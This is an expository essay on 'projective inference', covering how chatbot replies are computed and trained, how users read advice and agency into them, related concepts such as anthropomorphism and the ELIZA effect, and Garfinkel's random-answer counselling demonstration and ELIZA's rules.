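# Projective inference: how users read agency and social roles into chatbot output

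## How a chatbot produces a reply

In 2024, Takuya Maeda and Anabel Quan-Haase introduced the term "projective inference" for the way chatbot users read computed text as the response of a social agent and supply the context and intentions themselves. A chatbot is a program that takes typed messages and returns text in ordinary language. Its core is a language model, a mathematical function that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. People consult chatbots about homework and tax forms, as well as quarrels, illnesses and debts. How much the program is really an adviser, and how much of that role the reader adds, depends partly on how the text is produced.

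A user might type, "Should I tell my sister I can't lend her the money?" and the chatbot might reply, "I think you should be honest with her."

### From scores to words

Software first splits the user's message into tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes word fragments or punctuation marks. From the sequence of tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The software then picks one token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This loop stops when the software picks a special token that marks the end. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the loop as how a model that can only predict text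 also generates it.

Suppose the reply so far is "I think you should be" and, unrealistically, only three words could follow, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to each score gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each result by that total gives the probabilities in the third column below.

| Candidate word | Score | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
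| honest | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| gentle | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| firm | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The software usually samples the next word, drawing it at random according to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin explain that always taking the most probable word makes the text generic and repetitive, and the same input always produces the same output. But plain sampling sometimes picks an odd word that spoils the sentence, because although each odd word is improbable, there are many of them. A common remedy is to adjust the temperature, a number by which the software divides every score before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, which makes the top word more probable, as the last column shows. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

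In this invented case, about one user in four would read "I think you should be gentle with her" at the ordinary setting, and about one in nine at the lower temperature. Users can therefore get different advice from the same question and the same scores. Each user sees only one draw, with no sign of the alternatives. The chosen word also affects the rest of the reply, because the model computes every later score from a sequence that includes it.

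### What pretraining produces

The scores depend on the parameters, which come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text had continued with "honest", the penalty would be about 0.4 for a model that gave the word a probability of 0.67, and about 2.4 for a model that gave it 0.09. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats the process. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the correct answer. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens of text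 in the corpus, including material from later stages of training.

Engineers call the result a base model. It continues documents rather than answering people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists of similar ones. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows real output from the base version of a small model, Ministral-3-8B. Given a prompt asking for three causes of the First World War, the model continued it as a page from a homework-help website, with user names, ID numbers and the time of posting.

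A base model might likewise continue the question about the sister with "She has asked twice since Christmas, and my husband is furious", as in a letter to an advice column. It might add a username, a date and three replies from strangers who disagree with one another. It might also produce the next item in a questionnaire about family finances, or a line of dialogue from a novel. All of these are reasonable continuations because people have written plenty of text of each kind. Some of them contain advice, but it would be from one character in the document to another, not to the actual user.

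### What post-training rewards

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It usually begins with examples. People, or now more often other models, write good responses to many requests, and the developers train the model on them with the same next-token penalty as before. Lambert describes one change from pretraining, which is that the training program ignores errors on the user's words and counts only errors on the response, so the model practices producing replies but not questions. Around the release of ChatGPT, the accepted recipe used some 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million.

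Because each example shows only one good reply, developers also collect preferences to teach the model the difference between an acceptable reply and a better one. A rater might compare "I think you should be honest with her" with "Just say no, it's your money" and mark the first as better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies raters will favour. They then adjust the chatbot's model with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score more probable and the rest less probable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert stresses that it scores the complete response, whereas the earlier stages grade each token separately, and that much of its effect is on style. For example, one reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation might say to practise and stop overthinking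 it, while a warmer reply would first acknowledge that the situation sounds stressful. The University of New Mexico page also attributes the direct address and sympathetic openings of chatbot replies to this stage, and describes a model's apparent values as largely the averaged preferences of its raters.

Raters are no longer the only source of reward. Some developers have a model judge replies against a written list of principles. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result directly, and reinforcement learning on such tasks is now a large part of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this training, notes that many developers of reasoning and agent models skip preference tuning altogether. Automatic checks are little help with the reply about the sister, because no program can check whether honesty was the right course. The reward for that reply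 has to come from someone's preferences or principles. According to the same guide, reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that never occurs. If that is right, the phrases and attitudes behind "be honest with her" owe much to the people who wrote the pretraining text and the examples, and the later stages mostly select among those phrases and attitudes.

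The large companies publish only outlines of their current practice, but these agree with this picture. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a safety and capability report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on public, private and machine-generated text, followed by post-training meant to make the model an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. The company also hires crowd workers to choose between responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes using reinforcement learning to train the company's models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. A chain of thought is also text generated token by token. The model may have generated several hundred words about the loan, the family and what the user seems to want before it produced the eight words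 about the sister, and the visible reply then depends on those earlier words as well.

### How the software marks whose turn it is

A chatbot's model continues text, so its input must show that the text is a conversation and that the chatbot's turn comes next. A short piece of code called the chat template adds this information. It labels each message "system", "user" or "assistant" and joins the messages into a single sequence, with special tokens at the message boundaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these tokens as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure and no ordinary meaning.

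In rough outline, the sequence for the example begins with instructions under the label "system". A marker then opens the user's turn, the question about the sister follows, and another marker closes the turn. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, as it would continue any other text, until the software samples the end marker. If the user writes back, "But won't she be hurt?", the template formats the whole conversation again, including the first reply, and ends with a marker that opens a new assistant's turn.

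The instructions at the top are the system prompt. The company or app developer who runs the chatbot writes them, and the user does not normally see them. Jurafsky and Martin quote from the 1,700-word system prompt of an older model, Claude Opus 4, which included an instruction to keep a natural, warm and empathetic tone in conversations that are emotional or involve advice. That instruction was already in place when a user asked the model about a sister and a loan.

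A base model will already serve as a crude assistant if its input looks like a dialogue between a user and an assistant, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recall in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay by researchers at Anthropic. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations, each with a helpful assistant, before the user's request. After those examples, a helpful answer is the most likely continuation. Side-by-side demonstrations of base and finished models therefore call for some caution. The University of New Mexico team gave its base model bare text and gave the finished model the same prompts inside a chat template. People would normally run each model this way, but it means that the difference in output reflects the template as well as the training.

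### "It only predicts the next word"

People often say that chatbots predict the next token. This is correct about the form of the output, since every token in the reply about the sister came from a list of next-token probabilities, and about the goal of pretraining. A 2026 forum post, *next token prediction is a misleading term*, objects to the further conclusion that such a system must be guessing or cannot do some particular task. This limited objection is sound because a goal does not determine the means of reaching it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28. To predict its digits reliably, for this and millions of other pairs of numbers, a model needs something that does the job of multiplication.

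That argument concerns what good prediction requires, but finding out what a given model computes takes experiments. Rhyming couplets have become the most popular test because the second line has to end on a particular sound. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict the final word of the second line from the model's activity at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. The probes did far better than similar probes at the same distance in general text, and the effect was weaker in smaller models.

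A probe can find information that the model never uses, so interventions provide better evidence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) altered the internal features that represent the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line in Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then tended to end on the new rhyme, and the words leading up to it changed too. Findings differ on how far the planning goes. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a model as planning implicitly only if it represents the goal word early and chooses intermediate words that make the goal word more likely. It reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 models. The Qwen-3 study found only the early representation in its couplets. Either result shows that a model can compute something about later words even though it emits one word at a time, but neither establishes whether the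 model was already preparing "honest" when it began the reply about the sister with "I think". Advice doesn't have to rhyme, and in general text the probes found that information about coming words declines steadily with distance.

Post-training makes the phrase even less apt. After pretraining alone, a probability of 0.67 for "honest" is an estimate of how often such a text would continue with that word. After reinforcement learning, it also reflects how well whole replies containing the word have scored. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, treat the two as separate stages and analyse what the second adds. Marks and colleagues would still keep the word "prediction". On their view, a post-trained model still predicts text, but it now predicts the words of one character, the assistant, whose traits the developers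 have refined. The two descriptions are compatible, and on both, the high probability of "honest" results partly from the judgements of raters and the instructions of a company.

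## What projective inference means

The phrase plays on the engineering term "inference", which refers to a trained model computing an output. In this sense, the reply "I think you should be honest with her" is a predictive inference. In *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) write that for certain users, predictive inferences become projective ones, or "inferences made by a projected agency". By this definition, the inference belongs to a figure the user has imagined. The user with the sister pictures an adviser who has thought the matter over, and reads the reply as that adviser's conclusion.

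In *Misplaced Capabilities*, a short conference abstract that builds on the joint paper, Maeda (2024) uses the term differently, for a one-sided dynamic in which users "impose their own agency, experiences, and biases" to give the output a context. In this sense, it is the user who infers from a string of words that someone meant them. The joint paper also shifts to this meaning in a passage on how users may bring in stereotypes when they recreate a social context for a chatbot's output.

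Projective inference is more usefully defined as an inference by the user than as one by an imagined adviser. The user reads predictive output as an agent's social response and supplies the context and intentions. Researchers can study this reading because it leaves traces in what the user says and does next. They can't observe an imagined adviser's inference, and the text is the same whether or not someone imagines an adviser. For example, a user who thinks "it wants me to stop hiding my savings from her" is making a projective inference, but one who pastes the reply into a slide as a sample of chatbot prose is not.

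This definition leaves open whether the system has intentions of its own. Maeda and Quan-Haase hold that it has none, but a reader can supply an intention and be right, as people sometimes are about a terse letter from a stranger. The reader also need not sincerely believe that the chatbot has the intention. Maeda and Quan-Haase list habitual politeness, playfulness and immersion among the reasons people treat a chatbot as an Other, and add that none of this has to involve delusion.

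### From puppets to chatbots

Maeda credits the idea to Luke Stark, who is also at Western University in Canada. In *Animation and Artificial Intelligence*, Stark (2024) argues that chatbots are animated characters, like puppets and cartoons. He takes his definition of animation from the anthropologist Teri Silvio, who describes it as "the projection of qualities perceived as human", such as life, will and personality, from the self into the surroundings. Silvio holds that people do this when they create things as well as when they perceive and interact with them, so makers project too. A Chinese dragon puppet, for example, needs both several people to move it and a crowd that sees a dragon. Stark counts OpenAI's technical staff, low-paid content moderators in Kenya, everyone whose writing went into the training text, and the user among ChatGPT's animators. Projective inference refers only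 to the user's part in this process.

Silvio contrasts animation with performance. The audience of a live actor tends towards introjection, which means taking a figure into oneself, for example by identifying with a character or envying the actor. The audience of a puppet tends towards projection. Silvio told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon in an interview that she noticed the difference during fieldwork in Taiwan. She had studied opera, and she asked fans who dressed up as characters from a televised puppet series the same questions she had asked opera actresses, such as whether they identified with the character and how they got into the role. The fans looked puzzled. They described being in costume by saying, "It's like the character is with me", and never reported feeling that they were the character. A user who finds that a chatbot understands them is in a similar position, since they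 see the chatbot as someone else who is on their side.

Animated figures encourage projection partly by leaving things out. *The Animated Turn* (Gershon and McGlothlin, 2025) points to the bold outlines and sparse detail of cartoon characters, which leave an audience room for its own feelings. Silvio's 2010 article, excerpted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024), includes a remark about puppets that have no mouths but still seem to spectators to smile at the right moments.

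This theory does not fit chatbots neatly. Stark notes that simple drawings often work better on an audience than lifelike ones, whereas with text the more sophisticated system gives the stronger illusion of sentience. If people projected only to fill gaps, a fluent and detailed reply should leave them less to project. One way to keep the theory is to place the gap in what readers know about the source of the text. A reply can be complete as advice and still leave out who is giving it and why.

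Chatbots also differ from puppets in that they respond to the individual. Stark calls the result "synthetic introjection", in which the user takes something in as well as projecting something out. After reading "be honest with her", for example, the user may begin to see themselves as someone who has been evasive. On Stark's account, only the human's views change in such an exchange, and influence runs one way, from the makers through the character to the audience. Projective inference covers only what the user projects out.

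The word "inference" also has a source in Stark's paper, which uses it both for an audience's conjecture of a whole character from a few formal clues and for a model's conjecture of the best output from a user's input. The second use is why Stark would rather call generative AI "inferential". This double use may explain why the joint paper and Maeda's abstract attribute the inference to different parties.

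Stark goes further and claims that the animation view "entirely forecloses" any need to consider whether ChatGPT is sentient, but that does not follow. An account of how audiences give life to puppets applies to puppets because people already know what is inside them. Determining whether a chatbot is equally empty requires evidence about chatbots.

### From opaque system to social response

Maeda and Quan-Haase's argument has four steps, which the question about the sister can illustrate.

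1. The system is opaque. Often even its programmers cannot tell why it produced a particular reply, and users see only the reply. This leaves them space to project a meaning of their own.
2. The output is partial. People choose their words by what stands out in a situation that both sides know, but a model computes likely words without that shared situation. "I think you should be honest with her" leaves open what the honesty should be about. It could be the user's savings, or the last loan, which the sister never repaid.
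3. The user fills in what is missing, so that the reply makes sense and bears on the problem. The user takes it to be about the unpaid loan, and experiences a series of separate outputs as one continuous conversation against a common background. Maeda and Quan-Haase therefore regard the chatbot's contribution as partly the user's own product.
4. The output now looks like a social response. A sequence of probable words has become advice from someone who grasped the problem. From here, they argue, users may go on to assign the chatbot a role and to trust it in a one-sided way.

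Much of this would also describe a text message from a friend. The friend's motives are hidden, the message is short, and the recipient has to work out what the friend meant. We wouldn't call that projection if the friend really had that meaning in mind, so the argument also assumes that the chatbot has nothing in mind. Maeda and Quan-Haase take this premise from a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that meaning arises from a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, and that a model which handles only forms has no access to meaning. Maeda and Quan-Haase also cite a 2022 study by Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick as a reason to doubt that models process prompts as instructions in the way people do. That study tested models far weaker than today's, and Bender and Koller's view of meaning is a disputed philosophical position.

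The second step is also too strong. If the user mentioned the unpaid loan two messages earlier, the model's input includes it and the reply can refer to it, so the user has less to fill in. The amount of projection should therefore vary between conversations, depending on how much the user has already written. Maeda and Quan-Haase offer a conceptual framework for later studies to test, and they report no measurements of their own.

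They also allow that users sometimes project to make up for something missing in their lives, which they suggest calling "projective desire". They model this idea on Silvio's work on *otaku*, devoted anime fans who project an impossible desire onto fictional characters. Another example is Patrick Galbraith's study of *LovePlus*, a Japanese video game in which the player conducts a relationship with a character. Players reported feeling affirmed in a way that compensated for a masculinity they thought they lacked. A more explicit reply about the loan would leave the user less to fill in, but would do little about a longing for approval that the user brought to the conversation.

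Developers shape a chatbot's personality by rewarding a particular manner during post-training, and the system prompt for Claude Opus 4 explicitly asked for warmth. A user who finds such a chatbot warm has noticed something about it. The joint paper therefore attributes too much to the user when it treats the personality people find in a chatbot as probably just a projection of their own experiences and biases, on the grounds that the replies come from patterns in training data. Maeda's abstract describes anthropomorphism as both "enacted" by chatbots through design choices and projected by users. Enacted features are present in the system's behaviour whoever reads the text, while projected features come from the reader and might differ between readers.

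### Neighbouring notions

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, is the broadest and most loosely defined of the related terms. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) cites a review of 57 robotics studies that found seven definitions of the term and found that the most common practice was to give no definition. Projective inference is narrower because it requires a piece of output and a reader who takes that output as a response.

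Anthropomimesis is the work of designers, which Axelsson and Shevlin define by quoting Shevlin (2025) as "the design and implementation of humanlike features in AI systems". Shevlin calls the result weak if the resemblance is superficial, as in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords, and robust if the system resembles human thought and behaviour much more closely, as ChatGPT does. Axelsson and Shevlin expect that human-like features will usually lead people to attribute more human qualities to a machine, although too much human-likeness can seem fake and have the opposite effect. People also attribute human qualities to machines that nobody designed to look or act human.

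*Humanizing Machines* (2025) defines anthropomorphism as a reciprocal phenomenon, in which designers embed human-like cues and interpreters project their response onto the artifact. This is a fair description of what usually happens, but using one word for both makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Some measuring tools have the same weakness. Axelsson and Shevlin give the example of a robot database that uses recorded features, such as eyelashes and noses, to predict how human-like people will find a robot.

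*AI Automatons* (2025) points out that until recently only people produced language, so a system trained on large amounts of it can also easily seem human without its developers intending it. "Enacted" is therefore a broader term than "anthropomimetic", since it covers human-likeness that results from training as well as human-likeness that designers add on purpose.

The ELIZA effect is named after the same early chatbot. Stark cites a definition that describes it as the tendency to treat programs that respond to us as if they were more intelligent than they are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Under both definitions the user is wrong, whereas a projective inference may be right or wrong. A projective inference also need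 not be favorable to the program. A user who takes "be honest with her" as a brush-off has attributed an intention to the chatbot without crediting it with any extra intelligence.

In psychology, projection often has the narrower meaning of seeing in others the qualities one disowns in oneself. Gershon and McGlothlin describe a kind of stereotype that forms this way. Chatbot users may project something they disown, but they may just as well supply a fond memory or a reasonable guess. In *Projective Anthropomorphism as a Dialogue with Ourselves*, Jones uses a similar-sounding term for a cultural process in which people project existential anxieties and desires onto the humanoid automata of myth and science fiction.

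The closest idea to projective inference is what Freire and colleagues call "linguistic pareidolia", the impression of a mind behind language that is coherent, responsive or emotional. The term comes from pareidolia, the experience of seeing faces in clouds. A person can have this impression while reading a machine-written essay addressed to nobody, whereas projective inference also involves a response to the reader, with a background and a purpose. The comparison with clouds is limited because a cloud looks like a face by coincidence, while a chatbot's output reads like the work of an adviser because people wrote the training text and raters chose the replies they preferred.

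The following cases, all invented, separate the notions as far as possible.

| Notion | A case of it and, as nearly as possible, of nothing else |
|---|---|
| Projective inference | A user of a base model takes its raw continuation as a river spirit's warning about a sister |
| Anthropomorphism | A driver calls a car stubborn because it will not start on cold mornings |
| ELIZA effect | A taxpayer assumes that a keyword-matching help page has worked out their whole tax position |
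| Projection in psychology | A man who resents his sister, and would never admit it, is sure that she resents him |
| Pareidolia | A hiker sees a face in a cloud |
| Anthropomimesis | A bank gives its telephone menu a name and a warm voice, and callers simply key in their account numbers |

The river spirit example is far-fetched because the concepts usually overlap. Someone who takes the reply about the loan as a wise friend's advice is making a projective inference, anthropomorphising, and probably subject to the ELIZA effect, and the product they are responding to was designed with human-like features. Replacing the friend with a spirit removes the human psychology from what the user infers, and using a base model removes most of the human-like design. The help page example is open to dispute because Freire and colleagues class the ELIZA effect as a form of anthropomorphism, which means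 every case of the effect is also a case of anthropomorphism. The example falls outside anthropomorphism only on the definition that Stark cites, and only if intelligence is not a specifically human quality.

### How much the text can establish

A reader who finds care in a reply may be projecting it or recognising something that is there. How far the reader can tell which from the text is partly a question of probability. The reply about the sister has two possible explanations. It may come from a caring adviser, an agent that wants things to go well for the user, or from a trained imitator, a system that developers trained to write as a caring adviser would but that has no such desire.

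Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds between two such explanations:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a caring adviser wrote the reply, divided by its probability if a trained imitator did. Suppose the adviser would write a reply like this one 55% of the time and the imitator 50% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.1. A user who gave the caring adviser a 20% chance beforehand started with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the ratio gives new odds of 0.275, which correspond to a probability of 0.275 / 1.275, or about 22%, so the reply has hardly changed the user's estimate. Successful training pushes the ratio towards 1, because the imitator is trained to write what the adviser would have written.

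| Probability of a caring adviser beforehand | After text with a ratio of 1.1 | After evidence with a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 9% |
| 20% | 22% | 56% |
| 80% | 81% | 95% |

With a ratio of 1.1, three users who disagree before reading the same text will disagree almost as much afterward. Their conclusions depend mostly on their prior expectations, so if one of them ends up certain that the chatbot cares, that certainty did not come from the text.

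A long conversation can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If twenty warm replies were independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, their combined ratio would be about 6.7, enough to raise the user's estimate from 20% to 63%. But the same training produced all twenty, and an imitator that can write one such reply can write the rest, so the ratio for the whole conversation stays close to 1.

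An experimenter could test for projective inference by showing identical replies to people with different expectations and asking them what the chatbot meant and why it gave that advice. If their answers vary with their expectations, that variation is projected. The experimenter could then change the replies while keeping the mix of readers the same, to see how much the chatbot's own behaviour contributes. If expectations barely affected the answers, projective inference would explain little about how people interpret chatbots.

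*The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) gives grounds for caution about such reasoning. When a being presumed unintelligent does something intelligent, people often admit the performance but dismiss it as imitation. Gilestro finds this pattern in the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley, in research on animals and in current debates about language models. Anyone who sets the ratio at 1 for every behaviour falls into this trap, because no evidence could then favour the caring adviser. A ratio near 1 is reasonable only for behaviour that training aimed at, and only on the question of care. The same text can be strong evidence on other questions. For example, a reply that takes up the sister, the money and the user's reluctance is far more likely to come from a system that keeps track of what the user wrote than from one that issues stock phrases.

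A system's history matters as well as its behaviour. *AI Mimics and AI Children* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) opens with a story in which aliens land on Earth and we know they are conscious. If one of these aliens had never encountered human language or manners and still comforted someone in distress, imitation of humans would be a poor explanation, and the ratio would be well above 1.

For a chatbot, the evidence most likely to change the ratio comes from situations where a caring adviser and a trained imitator would behave differently. For example, raters may tend to favour replies that agree with the user. If training had rewarded agreement and the chatbot still kept warning users about plans likely to hurt them, that would be some evidence of care. If a single line in the system prompt could remove every sign of concern, even when a user was in danger, the ratio would fall below 1. Developers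 could also train a version without the sympathetic examples and see whether it still showed concern, although it could have learned this from the pretraining text.

Researchers could also look inside the model, as in the experiment on rhyming couplets, for features that represent the user's welfare, alter them, and check whether the advice changes to match. But a positive result would be hard to interpret, because the point Marks and colleagues made about multiplication may apply here too. A system that imitates a caring adviser well enough, in enough situations, might need something that does part of what caring does. The model could then be both a trained imitator and, in part, a caring adviser, and a calculation that makes the user choose between the two would omit that possibility.

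## How text comes to be read as an answer or advice

Maeda and Quan-Haase's argument depends on users filling in what a reply leaves out. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied this in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (1959). Ten undergraduates asked a counsellor about personal problems, and all ten reported receiving advice, although the counsellor's answers came from a table of random numbers.

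### Random answers taken as advice

Garfinkel, who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the students that the Department of Psychiatry was exploring new ways to advise people about personal problems. Each student met an experimenter who posed as a counsellor in training, described a serious problem to him, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The experimenter listened from the next room over an intercom, waited a standard time and said "My answer is yes" or "My answer is no". After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded comments in private. Garfinkel had fixed the order of the answers beforehand, and everyone who asked the same number of questions got the same series.

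Garfinkel printed two of the transcripts in full. One student, who was Jewish, had been dating a girl who was not, and sensed that his father disliked it. The other had poor grades in physics and wondered whether to change to mathematics. Both students received the same first nine answers: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. The first student said afterwards that the answers were what he would have expected from someone who fully understood the situation. The second, whose tenth and eleventh answers were both yes, concluded that he should leave university and take a commission in the Air Force.

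Random answers soon contradict each other. The first student heard that he should stop seeing the girl, and two questions later that he should go on seeing her even if his father's permission seemed insincere. This surprised him, and he supposed the counsellor did not know how sensitive his father was. The physics student heard that he could improve his study habits and later that he could not. He used the second answer in his next question, asking whether the counsellor still believed, "on the basis of this", that he could get a degree. The answer was no, although it had earlier been yes, and he accepted it as the current verdict.

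Other participants decided that the counsellor had learned more or changed his mind, or that they had phrased the question badly. Some waited for a later answer to explain an earlier one. They also adjusted their questions to fit the answers. The first student asked whether he and his future wife should tell their children about the religious difference or let them believe there had never been one. The answer was "no", which doesn't choose between the two options. He agreed with it because the children would find out anyway, and took it as advice to tell them.

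Garfinkel reports that participants very commonly credited the counsellor with their own words. When the physics student asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, and heard "no", he recorded that the counsellor "says I shouldn't come to school and study". Garfinkel also reports that all the participants were surprised to learn how much of the advice they had contributed.

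He called their procedure the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats something they observe, such as a "yes", as a document, or evidence, of an underlying pattern, such as the counsellor's view of the problem. The person infers the pattern from the separate answers and also uses the pattern to interpret each answer, so when an answer doesn't seem to fit, they can revise the pattern rather than abandon it. To judge whether the advice was sensible, the students also relied on what they assumed any adviser would know about families, marriages and universities.

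Students who suspected a trick still used the same method of interpretation. They took the answers as signs of deceit and had trouble seeing them as unconnected with their questions. Their suspicions were least likely to last when the answers agreed with what they already thought.

The evidence is thin by the standards of an experiment. Garfinkel called it a demonstration, designed to exaggerate the method so that he could examine it. He had ten students and no comparison group with a real counsellor, and he mostly writes "typically" or "many" rather than giving counts. The set-up also encouraged interpretation. The students were promised that the counsellor would answer as well as he could, any yes or no was a grammatical reply to their questions, and the request for comments after each answer invited them to find something to comment on. The demonstration shows that people can find coherent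 advice in random answers, but not how often they would do so without this encouragement or whether anyone would have acted on the advice.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

A few years later, a computer program put users in a similar position. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, a separate file of rules called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist using Carl Rogers's method of reflecting a patient's statements back. His paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes both the program's method and the script, so readers can work out how it would respond to a new sentence. For example, a user might type, "My sister wants me to lend her money."

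1. **Keywords.** The program scans the sentence from left to right for words on its list. Each keyword has a rank, and the highest rank wins. Here the only keyword with rules of its own is "my", which has rank 2. If the sentence had also contained "I", which has rank 0, "my" would still have won. During the scan, the program exchanges first-person and second-person words, which gives "your sister wants you to lend her money".
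2. **Decomposition.** The first rule for "my" looks for "your" followed at any distance by a word with the tag "family". "Sister" has that tag. The rule splits the sentence into five parts: nothing, "your", nothing, "sister", and "wants you to lend her money".
3. **Reassembly.** The program inserts parts of the sentence into a template. Four templates belong to this rule, and the program uses them in rotation each time the rule applies.

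| Template | Reply |
|---|---|
| Tell me more about your family | TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY |
| Who else in your family + part 5 | WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY WANTS YOU TO LEND HER MONEY |
| Your + part 4 | YOUR SISTER |
| What else comes to mind when you think of your + part 4 | WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR SISTER |

The program produced the second reply only by copying six words into a template, though it could be read as a shrewd question about whether the whole family relies on the user for money. The same template would turn "Should I tell my sister I can't lend her the money" into "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY YOU CAN'T LEND HER THE MONEY".

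If a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a stock remark such as "PLEASE GO ON" or returns to something the user typed earlier. It stores reworded copies of sentences in which "my" is the top keyword so that it can return to them. This explains an impressive reply in the conversation Weizenbaum published. The user has said that her boyfriend made her come to the session, and later that her father is afraid of everybody. Asked what else comes to mind, she types "Bullies." ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program had fetched the stored sentence about the boyfriend because "bullies" was not on its keyword list, but a reader may see a therapist connecting the boyfriend with the bullies.

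Anyone with a Unix-like computer can now try the original ELIZA. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they restored it from a printout found in Weizenbaum's archives and ran it on an emulated IBM 7094.

The therapist's role made ELIZA's ignorance acceptable. Weizenbaum's example is a patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears, "Tell me about boats." The patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The same words would be alarming from a travel agent. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, quotes Weizenbaum's later comparison with cocktail parties, where people keep up a conversation they only half follow. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built the program mainly to study how people interpret and misinterpret such exchanges, and did not intend to build a chatbot.

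According to Weizenbaum's paper, a speaker who feels understood defends that impression by crediting the partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, all of which are "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. But Weizenbaum expected that, while an odd reply might at first make the partner seem deeper, the whole image could collapse once the speaker's excuses for such replies became too elaborate or contradicted each other.

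### Delusion or ordinary competence

Garfinkel wanted to find that point of collapse. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs his unpublished work with chatbots from his archive. He worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968 alongside several of Weizenbaum's collaborators, and in 1969 moved to LYRIC, a teaching program at UCLA that could run similar scripts. In a recorded meeting, he compared ELIZA to one of two violinists. It supplies half of each exchange, and nobody can say what that half is doing until the other player joins in.

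In one LYRIC run, Garfinkel typed little except hesitations. To "Uh" the program replied "PLEASE ELABORATE", and to "Well" it replied "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE." After several more pauses, it printed "MY OPINION ISN'T IMPORTANT, MACHINE DOWN". Garfinkel considered this a good result because a breakdown exposes a rule that nobody notices while the conversation runs smoothly. Here, the rule was that a listener should be able to tell a pause from an answer. His student William Korn typed the words of a Beatles song and wrote scripts that randomised the program's replies, as in the yes–no demonstration.

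The archive holds fifteen LYRIC runs, which probably ended because a grant application failed. They were trials by researchers who knew how the scripts worked, so they don't show how ordinary users responded. They are more useful as illustrations of Garfinkel's theory that people in conversation assume everyone involved is competent and following the same rules, until something goes clearly wrong. People also let unclear remarks pass, expecting later ones to explain them. On this view, ELIZA's users interpreted its replies the same way they interpret what people say in conversation.

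Weizenbaum came to a harsher conclusion, writing in a 1976 book that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The two men agreed that the apparent insight came from the user, as Weizenbaum had already written in his 1966 paper, but they differed over whether the user had made a mistake.

Garfinkel's account fits some of Weizenbaum's office workers better than "delusion" does. They knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted to be alone with it, so they held no false belief about what it was. The participants in the yes–no demonstration, however, wrongly believed that someone had considered their questions, and they were intensely chagrined to learn otherwise. They had reasoned as people normally do, but from a false premise, so ordinary competence can explain how people arrive at a reading even when that reading is wrong.

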